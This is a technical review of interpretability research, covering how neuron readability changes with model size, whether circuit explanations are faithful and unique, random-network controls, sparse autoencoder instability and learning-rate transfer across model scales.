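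Mitra's account of artificial networks fits image classifiers better than language models, which typically train on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter. If anything, this strengthens the contrast with brains, which seem more likely than language models to be overparameterised. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds and has about 100 trillion synapses, or roughly 100,000 for every second of life. This ratio isn't directly comparable to parameters per token, because each second brings a great deal of information.

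Mitra therefore agrees with Hasson and colleagues about the number of parameters but disagrees about how much inherited structure guides them. That structure might help engineers build networks that learn from less data, as Mitra hopes, but it wouldn't necessarily make them interpretable, because a network can inherit its large-scale wiring and still store what it learns in millions of connections that no one can understand.

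Whittington and Dorrell disagree more directly with the claim that brains are opaque. They suggest that the brain is more interpretable than people often think, because recordings from single neurons have repeatedly revealed how it solves a problem. For example, recordings from neurons that release dopamine showed that the brain learns from the difference between expected and actual rewards. Their best cases involve rewards, navigation and planning, while Hasson and colleagues concentrate on faces and language. Both groups could be right about the areas they know best, in which case a brain-like language model might still be hard to interpret.

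## Does a larger network mean a less readable one?

A larger network should be harder to read if the difficulty comes from how many numbers it contains, but easier if it comes from superposition, where features outnumber neurons and have to overlap. With five dimensions, the toy network that squeezed five features into two could have given each feature its own. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, mention the extra room for features as a reason to expect larger models to be more readable. But a larger network usually trains on more data and learns more features, so features might outnumber neurons at any size.

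"Readable" can mean that each part is clear or that the whole explanation is short. The evidence so far suggests that single neurons don't get harder to read as networks grow, but that an explanation has to include more of them.

### Image models of different sizes

Zimmermann and colleagues tested nine image classifiers with 6.8 to 89 million parameters. For each neuron-like unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new images would activate it more, so guessing would score 50%. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units. With photographs as examples, they were right about 80% of the time for every model, and neither more parameters nor more training images raised the score. Scores were slightly lower for the newest designs than for GoogLeNet, the oldest.

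The test was easy because, in a large collection, one of the two new images was among those that activated the unit most and the other was among those that activated it least. Scores dropped sharply when the researchers chose less extreme images. The models also differed in architecture, and the largest had only 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. Still, the results are decent evidence that size alone didn't make units easier to interpret.

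Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. After some ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change to its size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions of the network over a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. In a small version, one neuron responds to many kinds of car, while a larger version has separate neurons for particular kinds.

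If this is right, a shortage of neurons makes each neuron's meaning broader but doesn't force it to combine unrelated meanings. However, this is one expert's judgement, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues measured how well nearly 2,000 people could predict each unit's response.

### Circuits made of neurons

Language models are much larger, and many researchers had given up on interpreting their neurons. In 2023, an article on the Transformer Circuits Thread concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. Arora and colleagues challenged that conclusion by building circuits from the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B and comparing them with circuits built from sparse autoencoder features.

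The model's task was to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", it should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". Harder examples put a second noun in between, as in "The athlete that the managers like". The researchers measured the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs. They chose the most important neurons using 300 pairs of sentences, then tested the circuit on 40 other pairs, with every neuron outside the circuit set to its average activation:

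faithfulness = (circuit's gap − baseline gap)/(full model's gap − baseline gap)

The baseline is the gap when all the neurons are at their averages. If the full model's gap is 5, the baseline is 1 and the circuit's gap is 4.6, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. The researchers also set only the circuit's neurons to their averages. If the circuit contains everything that matters, this should bring the score close to 0.

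About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 came close to a perfect result on both tests. Autoencoder circuits needed about as many features. Using neurons also avoids reconstruction error, because they are part of the model itself.

Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output in place of its neurons, which is partly why they favoured autoencoders. That output mixes the activations of all the neurons, so one active neuron can change thousands of output values and make a circuit of output values look enormous. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. They suspect the circuits shrank because the nonlinear step, which acts on each neuron separately but not on the output values, encourages features to line up with neurons.

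The rest of the difference came from attribution, the method for deciding which neurons matter. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, estimates each neuron's effect by averaging slopes at several points, and can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result on the current input. RelP needs one backward pass, while their version of Integrated Gradients needs ten.

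RelP also avoids counting some effects twice. Suppose part of a network multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6. The slope of the output with respect to each number is the other number, so slope times value gives each number a credit of 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves these slopes, so each number gets a credit of 3 and the total is 6.

The same researchers repeated the Dallas experiment on a version of Llama that follows instructions. RelP found 257 important neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital", much like the features Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

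A short list of neurons still doesn't fully explain how a model does a task. For the verb task, Arora and colleagues also looked for the connections between neurons, starting with the top 1,000, and needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Neurons with one job

Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job depends partly on how many weak activations we include. One neuron responds mainly to the Titanic, but also weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata counts these as part of one job, but a stricter reader might count several. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Researchers have changed their models and tools since then, so the increase is not evidence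 about how a network's size affects its interpretability.

Tigges and colleagues used a less subjective test on another Qwen model. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used the description to predict the neuron's behaviour. The second model could distinguish passages that would activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Predicting the exact activation for each token was harder. When the researchers replaced strong activations with predicted ones, they undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

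Shone and Dunlap's finding that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron can score well on their measure even if it activates in many unrelated contexts. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which should make computations easier to follow through a deep model. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

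Neither Cammarata's estimate nor Shone and Dunlap's shows how readability changes with size. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, but these models differ in much more than size. The results may also depend on the choice of text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests testing neurons on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. This objection is fair because people most need explanations when a model does something unexpected.

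### Larger models use more neurons per token

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested the effect of scale more directly, using 23 open language models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each token, the test kept the most active neurons and set the rest to zero. It measured how many neurons each model needed to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%, the figure that Tigges and colleagues had reported for their model.

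| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed grew about 20.5-fold. On average, each doubling of the total raised the number needed by about 80%. Interactions could grow much faster, because 20.5 times as many neurons form about 420 times as many pairs, although the neurons in most pairs probably have little effect on each other.

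The narrower task helps explain why the verb circuit has only 200 neurons. The verb task compares two forms of one word, so neurons that raise the scores of both forms equally don't matter. Predicting ordinary text depends on all the information the model has about the next token. Arora and colleagues also set the unused neurons to their averages instead of zero, which disturbs the model less.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of size somewhat. Larger models start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is a smaller absolute increase for them and the test is stricter. It allows a rise of 0.087 from a loss of 3, but only 0.058 from a loss of 2. The test also measures how many neurons a model uses, not whether anyone can understand them. A model could need 286,000 neurons for a token and still have a clear description for each one. Nobody could read that many descriptions, but a program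 might be able to search or summarise them.

The post also questions how sparse the model in Tigges and colleagues' study is. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts but did not prune another expert that is always active. Counting that expert, they kept about 18% of the active neurons. If all the active neurons were ranked together, 12% would be enough. In two other models of this kind, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router sorted the tokens.

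### Do large models end up alike?

Scale could also help if large models converged on similar representations, because understanding one model would make the next easier to understand. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that this convergence happens even between image models and text models, and called the idea the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images with captions for one of their measures. For each image, they found the ten nearest images in a vision model's representation and the ten nearest captions in a language model's, then counted how many of the ten matched. Unrelated models would share about 1% by chance (10/1,023). They found more overlap in better language models. They also found convergence with global measures, which compare the similarities among all the samples.

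Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger models can get higher scores by chance. On global measures, wide representations look alike when there are few samples. Deep models also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and repeated the whole comparison. They then used the score that shuffled data would rarely exceed as the new zero:

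corrected score = (score − chance threshold)/(1 − chance threshold)

Suppose two large models score 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, and two small ones score 0.25 with a threshold of 0.05. The corrected scores are 0.14 and 0.21, so the small models are more alike.

After the correction, the correlation between language ability and linear CKA, a common global measure, fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between language ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

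*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, the researchers joined all 1,024 samples with the set of links that has the shortest total length, then counted the links that two models had in common. After the correction, this measure of the overall layout also generally rose with model size. They then gave each shared link less weight if its length differed between the two models. At one setting, a 10% difference cut a link's weight by about 61%, and the total agreement fell to 35% of its original level. A stricter rule was bound to lower the total somewhat, so the better evidence is that the increase with model size also faded as the rule became stricter.

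Even the agreement on neighbours may depend on the collection being small. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the trend towards more overlap in better language models was much weaker with a million samples. Among 1,024 images, a spaniel's nearest neighbours may just be other animals, whereas among a million they may all be spaniels. So models could agree on broad categories and still disagree on finer distinctions. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) therefore describes what two models share by listing the tests on which they agree, which seems more sensible than asking whether they converge in general.

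None of this shows that their neurons become more readable. Rotating a representation leaves every distance unchanged, so it doesn't affect these scores, but it can make neurons that each had one meaning respond to a mix of meanings. So two models could match perfectly even if only one had readable neurons. The Texas neurons in Llama are more relevant evidence because they resemble features in another company's model, but Arora and colleagues already knew which groups to look for.

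### Separating width, parameters and data

Larger models usually have more neurons, more parameters and more training data, so comparisons of existing models can't easily show which of these affects readability. In a standard language model, the number of parameters is roughly 12 × layers × width², not counting the table of word embeddings, so doubling the width quadruples the parameters. An experimenter could separate the effect of neurons from that of parameters by doubling a network's width and fixing three-quarters of the wider network's weights at zero.

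| Network | Width | Layers | Adjustable parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1,024 | 32 | 0.4 billion | 100 billion |
| Wide, mostly zeros | 2,048 | 32 | 0.4 billion | 100 billion |
| Wide, full | 2,048 | 32 | 1.6 billion | 100 billion |
| Wide, full, more data | 2,048 | 32 | 1.6 billion | 400 billion |

Each network differs from the one above it in only one of the three quantities. If networks are hard to read because they have many parameters, filling in the zeros should make the wide network harder to read. If they are hard to read because they have too few neurons, the wide network with zeros should be easier to read than the narrow one, and extra data might make the full network harder to read by giving it more features to store. If Cammarata is right, the neurons should be readable in all four networks but more specific in the wide ones.

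Fixing some of the wider network's weights at zero is a weakness of this design, because neurons with fewer connections may be easier to read for that reason alone. The experimenter could check this by fixing some of the narrow network's weights at zero too.

The experimenter should also examine the running total between layers. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects features to overlap in the running total but not in the neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, extra width might make the running total easier to read without much changing how readable the neurons are.

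Researchers could measure readability by asking people to predict neurons' activations on new and unusual text, without telling them which network the neurons come from. Each network would need several training runs with different random starts and its own well-tuned learning rate.

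## Are the explanations true to the network, and is there only one?

An explanation can be easy to read and still be wrong. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. Identifiability is whether the evidence supports only one explanation or several equally well. The two are separate, because different explanations can pass the same test of faithfulness.

### Two circuits for one gate

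*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in the field, gives a small example. A network has one input, x, which is 0 or 1. Neurons A and B each copy x, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. The standard test of a circuit, which ablates everything outside it, gives these results.

| Neurons kept | Output when x = 0 | Output when x = 1 | Same as full network? |
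|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| A only | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| B only | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | No |

The circuits with only A, only B, and both neurons all pass. Choosing the smallest doesn't settle which is right, because A and B are interchangeable. We can settle it by setting x to 0 and switching on each neuron separately. When we switch on A, the network outputs 1, but it would output 0 if only B mattered. Switching on B rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both neurons. We know which interventions to try in this example, but finding them in a large network is an open problem.

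### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and counted the explanations that fit the network. It has only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so a computer can try every circuit.

They first looked for circuits that compute XOR without the rest of the network, and found 85 that never made a mistake. They then labelled each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate that fitted its activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels, which gives about 45,500 explanations in total.

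They also worked in the other direction, starting with two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looking for neurons that might hold the intermediate results. To check a match, they copied those neurons' activations from a run on one input into a run on another and compared the output with the algorithm's prediction. Both algorithms passed this interchange test perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network.

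Some of the differences between explanations hardly matter. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of a single circuit. Two of them differ only in whether one neuron computes "P or Q" or just "P". These give different values only when Q is 1 and P is 0, which never happens in that circuit.

Other readings conflict more seriously. One neuron in the same circuit is less active when more of its inputs are 1. If we count the neuron as "on" above an activation of −0.003, it is on unless both inputs are 1, which makes it a NAND gate. If we set the threshold at 0.321, it is on only when both inputs are 0, which makes it a NOR gate.

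The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. With two neurons per hidden layer, the circuit-first method found a median of 38 explanations and the algorithm-first method found a median of 8. With five, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700, although the search skipped the densest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation.

Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which have to use the same neurons for many tasks, but nobody can list all the explanations for a model that large. The largest network in the study distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

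### What methods find in random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the analyses tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If we test 10,000 spots and accept a 5% risk of a false positive on each, about 500 will seem to respond by chance.

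A network with random weights can serve as a control for interpretability methods, because it has learned nothing for a method to discover. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares probes on trained language models with probes on 100 randomised copies. Probes are simple models trained to read some property from a network's activations.

- For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of a trained BERT model beat random guessing, but no layer reliably beat the randomised copies.
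- For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did.
- For the locations of places, the word embeddings of a small Pythia model already explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones.

Probes can succeed on random networks because the input already contains a lot of information. Even with random weights, "excellent" and "awful" produce different activations, and the probe can learn which is which. A probe that beats random guessing is therefore poor evidence that BERT learned about sentiment. BERT may still have learned something about it, since its advantage over the random copies tended to grow in later layers.

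Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, automatically written feature labels scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models, particularly at larger sizes. But in later layers, the trained models' features responded to a wider range of tokens, while the random models' features mostly still responded to only one or a few. A label such as "the word 'Tuesday'" can be accurate without describing anything the model has learned.

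Methods that intervene on the network can also mislead. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied the interchange test, which needs a rule for translating between activations and the algorithm's variables. They prove that if the rule can be as complicated as we like, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm. They also got a 100% match on language models with random weights, for the task of working out who receives something in a sentence. Those models had learned nothing, so the match came from the translation rule.

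Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear rules, but they must then assume that the network stores information linearly. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler rules became enough as training went on. The complexity of the rule may therefore be useful evidence, although they know of no principled way to weigh it against accuracy.

### Treating an explanation as an estimate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They would state which questions it should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured its errors. They would then report the size of the errors and how much the explanation changed with the data and method. If several explanations fitted equally well, they would report them all.

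They would also test the result against a null hypothesis, for example that a random network would do just as well. Suppose a method scores 0.8 on a trained network, and 3 of 100 randomised copies score at least 0.8. The p-value, which estimates how often a random network would do this well, is:

(3 + 1)/(100 + 1) ≈ 0.04

Twenty copies are enough to bring the p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them matches the trained network (1/21 ≈ 0.048). The test often requires no retraining, so it takes a modest amount of compute.

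This is a sensible minimum, but it only removes findings that a random network would also produce. The XOR network could easily beat its randomised copies and still have 45,500 explanations. To reduce that number, researchers need more varied interventions, like switching A on by hand in the OR example. The proposal also isn't meant for exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses.

### How much circuits vary

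Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when researchers repeat the search under slightly different conditions. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters. The tasks were making a verb agree with its subject, working out who receives something, and naming a year later than a given one. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index:

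overlap = connections in both circuits/connections in at least one

Two circuits with 20 connections each, 14 of them shared, have an overlap of 14/26, or 0.54.

| What changed | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| A resample of the same examples | 0.56 |
| A new data set of the same general kind | 0.79 |
| The wording of the prompts | 0.80 |

Each resample has as many examples as the original set but allows repeats, so it typically leaves out about 37% of the original examples. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 under resampling for calling a circuit stable, and the average here is well below that.

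The instability starts with the scores that researchers use to decide which connections belong in a circuit. In GPT-2 small, the researchers calculated exactly how much each connection mattered for each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average, so a connection that matters a lot for one prompt may matter much less for another. The fast approximations that researchers use on larger models added noise that often pushed the standard deviation above the average.

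The method's own settings had an even larger effect. On the task about years, the researchers changed how they combined scores across prompts and what they replaced the removed activations with. One version gave a circuit with 28 connections and the other a circuit with 10. The two shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so this measure of faithfulness gives little reason to prefer either.

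The lowest highlighted overlap, 0.071, is weaker evidence because it comes from the task about who receives something, where every circuit disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Two bad circuits can differ simply because the search failed.

Méloux and colleagues caution that instability doesn't prove non-identifiability. More prompts or better approximations might make the circuits stable, whereas no amount of data from the standard test would distinguish A from B in the OR example. They also counted all connections equally, so a stable core could be hidden among less important connections that vary.

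### Interpretability tools need tuning too

Researchers have to choose settings for their interpretability tools, much as developers do for training. To find a circuit, they choose how to approximate each connection's effect, how to combine the resulting scores, and what cut-off to use for including a connection. For a sparse autoencoder, two of the main choices are the size of the dictionary and how many features can be active at once.

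*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an autoencoder learns the wrong features when it is allowed too few active ones. Suppose two features of strength 1 point at right angles, and the autoencoder can use only one feature at a time. When both are present, it has to ignore one of them, which leaves a squared error of 1. If its direction for feature 2 tilts by 10° towards feature 1, the error when both are present falls to 0.66, and the error when feature 2 is alone rises from 0 to only 0.03. The tilted direction is wrong, but it has a lower average error unless feature 2 appears alone more than 11 times as often as it appears with feature 1.

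Chanin and Garriga-Alonso confirmed this with artificial data made from 50 known features, of which 11 were present on average. When an autoencoder could use only five at a time, the features it learned gave a reconstruction error of 2.73, while the true features gave 4.88. Researchers often compare autoencoders by this error at a given sparsity, so here they would choose the wrong features. Allowing too many active features also caused mixing, but did less damage.

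In two small language models, autoencoders detected known properties of text best when about 200 features were active per token. Many publicly available autoencoders have fewer than 100. One proposed way to spot a poorly chosen number is to measure how much the learned directions overlap, but this requires training several autoencoders and comparing them, the same trial and error that developers use for learning rates.

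A dictionary that is too small mixes features that tend to occur together. Even with fixed settings, the result depends on the random start. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features were shared across random starts.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that this is less damaging than it sounds. They found that the recurring features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The other features matter little individually, and as a group they occupy much the same region of activation space each time. Different autoencoders may therefore divide the same region in different ways.

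But good settings don't guarantee the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features and gave four autoencoder designs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Yet three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

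They also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some parts random. These scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making targeted changes to the model's output, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary autoencoders. The parts weren't entirely random in one version, where each feature's direction could still turn by up to 37° from its starting point, which leaves room for some learning. But if such a restricted autoencoder gets nearly the same scores, the scores are weak evidence that the features are real.

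### Rewording a sentence

We might expect an explanation to stay roughly the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on five families of open models. They compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording, using sparse autoencoders and transcoders. The table gives the overlap, averaged over layers.

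| Model | Tool | One word replaced by a synonym | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |
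| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.54 means about 14 of the 20 features stayed the same, and 0.20 means about seven did. Neither tool was consistently more stable.

Testing particular rewordings can't rule out larger errors on others, so Ladner and Althoff also used a verifier, the kind of program that Hadad and colleagues used to certify circuits in small vision networks. For each word in a sentence, they drew a region around the embeddings of all its synonyms. The verifier then looked for the smallest upper limit, δ, that it could prove on the difference between the tool's output and the model's activations at a given layer, anywhere in such a region. A separate search for inputs with large errors gave a lower limit on the worst error. In GPT-2, both limits tended to rise in later layers, so a weak verifier alone doesn't explain the growing error there.

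When the researchers retrained an autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 using the verifier's bounds, the certified error fell by about 90% and the number of active features fell by 81%, to an average of 13.9. Ladner and Althoff count the drop in active features as a gain in interpretability, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results suggest some caution, because an autoencoder with too few active features may be mixing features together.

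Even after retraining, the verifier could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features would survive every rewording. The autoencoder may not be the cause, because the model itself changed its predicted next token for 21% of the one-word replacements. A faithful explanation should change when the model's computation changes, and an autoencoder whose features never changed would get a perfect overlap while revealing nothing. Feature overlap is therefore hard to interpret by itself, and the certified error is the better measure of faithfulness. The verifier can't yet handle a whole language model, so the certified error covers only one layer at a time.

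### Can several explanations be right?

One defence of interpretability research is that several explanations can be correct at different levels. For example, the same computer can be sorting a list and switching transistors on and off. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but in the XOR study they deliberately looked for explanations of the same behaviour at the same level.

The defence still works for some of their cases. The neuron that could be a NAND gate or a NOR gate has three levels of activity, and it becomes less active as more of its inputs are 1. Both readings follow from this fuller description, and they conflict only if we insist that a neuron is either on or off. The defence doesn't work for the OR example, where "only A matters" is false.

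Another defence is that a partial explanation can be enough to control a model. In the Dallas experiment, Lindsey and colleagues changed the model's answer to "Sacramento", although their graph left out most of the computation. When critics argued that a related method could misrepresent a network's mechanism, the method's defenders replied in part that its explanations still helped people predict and change what the network does.

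In the OR example, a researcher who has found A but not B will correctly predict that switching A on turns the output on. But when x is 1, switching A off won't turn the output off, because B keeps it on. A partial explanation can be reliable for the interventions people have tried and still fail on the next one. This failure matters most to someone who wants to switch off a dangerous behaviour.

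A successful intervention is also weak evidence that the explanation behind it is right, since Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders changed models' outputs about as well as ordinary ones. This should concern anyone who wants to know what the model is doing, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to change the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends random controls even when researchers judge an explanation purely by its usefulness.

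## How much tuning has theory removed?

Theory has let developers do much of their tuning on small models instead of large ones, but it has eliminated much less of the tuning itself. How much developers save through this approach, called hyperparameter transfer, depends on how many settings the scaling rules cover and how accurate those rules are for large models. Researchers successfully used settings from a model with 40 million parameters to train one with 6.7 billion, but this early work mainly tested changes in width. Researchers have since tried harder cases.

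### Batch size, training length and separate modules

In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) tuned the hyperparameters of a 50-million-parameter language model trained on 1.6 billion tokens. They then rescaled these settings and used them, without further tuning, to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens.

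Even with the rules for width and depth, the best learning rate shifted when the batch size or the length of training changed, and the best weight decay shifted with the batch size. Mlodozeniec and colleagues corrected for this by extending the square-root rule for Adam to weight decay and to longer training. Their rules change a typical group of settings as follows.

| Setting | Starting value | Batch four times as large, same data | Four times the data, same batch |
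|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Momentum | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.975 |

If the data and the batch both grow fourfold, the number of steps stays the same and none of these settings has to change.

The researchers also gave 13 kinds of component, such as the attention weights, their own settings. On the small model, the best shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss. The separate settings still helped after the transfer to the large model, but less. The paper gives the large model's speed-up as 27% in one place and 32% in another, for a 420-fold or 600-fold increase in compute.

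The search was difficult because the learning rate at which training diverged differed between components by factors of 100 or more. Random search mostly produced failed runs or missed the best region, so the researchers had to search close to settings that already worked. But small runs take little compute. If each uses 1/420 as much as the large run, 42 of them add only 10%.

### Normalised and hybrid architectures

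Scaling rules derived for one architecture may fail on another. A normalised transformer keeps its activations, and the rows or columns of its weight tables, at a fixed length during training. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (Shigida, Hanin and Gromov, 2026) found that the best learning rate for this architecture changed with width and training length, although the design already included settings that scale with size.

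They traced the width problem partly to μP's assumption that the changes to a neuron's n incoming weights all push its output in the same direction, so that their combined effect grows as n. The growth they measured was between √n and n and varied during training, and they settled on n^¾. For a network five times as wide, this divides the hidden-layer learning rate by 3.3 instead of 5.

With the new rule, one learning rate suited models from 0.26 to 3.22 billion parameters, trained on about 21 billion tokens. The standard μP correction also worked fairly well, though the best learning rate drifted slightly. The researchers chose the value ¾ partly because it gave the best transfer, so it was fitted to the results as much as it was predicted by theory.

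The original μP rules turned out to work for hybrid models, which combine attention with state-space layers. State-space layers read a text in order and carry information forward in a memory of fixed size. Theorists had shown that these layers fall outside the mathematics behind μP and had derived special rules for them. In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested both sets of rules on seven architectures at three widths. The same learning rate was best every time under the original rules, but under the special rules the best rate changed with width in all six architectures that contained state-space layers.

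Seo and colleagues suggest that AdamW's separate step sizes already balance the different kinds of layer, so adding the special rules corrects for the same thing twice. The original rules also held at depths from 4 to 32 layers and in Nemotron-H, a commercial hybrid design. However, the main test tried learning rates about a factor of three apart, so it could have missed smaller shifts. Most runs were also short, and even the search at 1.24 billion parameters used only 492 million tokens per run.

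These models passed the practical test but failed the usual theoretical one, which checks that activations change by the same amount at every width. Developers can therefore use the rule on these models, but its theoretical justification doesn't explain why it works for them.

### The disagreement over depth

Dey and colleagues found that the best learning rate stayed the same across depths only when they divided each layer's contribution by L, the number of layers. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that dividing by √L also worked, and gave a slightly lower loss in their largest model. They point out that the code Dey and colleagues released uses the same value of one small AdamW constant for all weights, contrary to their paper's advice. This might explain the different results, but nobody has shown that it does.

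Other experiments complicate the picture:

- Shigida and colleagues found that normalised transformers with 8 to 128 layers transferred well with no depth correction at all. Lowering the hidden-layer learning rate with depth, as the √L approach recommends, made transfer worse.
- Wu and colleagues, whose rule lowers the learning rate as networks get deeper, tested it on a small vision transformer. Keeping the rate unchanged gave a higher training loss at six of seven new depths.
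- In *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026), versions of GPT-2 at seven depths had nearly the same best learning rate with an optimiser called Muon. With AdamW, the best rate fell slightly as the deeper models became unstable.

The right correction therefore seems to depend on the optimiser and on how the network combines its layers. For an ordinary transformer, dividing by L is the safest choice. Shigida and colleagues describe transfer under that rule as apparently uncontested, although researchers still disagree about why it works and whether √L would work as well.

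### Transfer against a fitted formula

The theory is weakest on how the learning rate should change with training length. Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive a learning rate that falls with the square root of the number of tokens. Shigida and colleagues found this decline too steep and fitted a cube root instead. For 100 times as many tokens, the first rule divides the learning rate by 10 and the second by 4.6.

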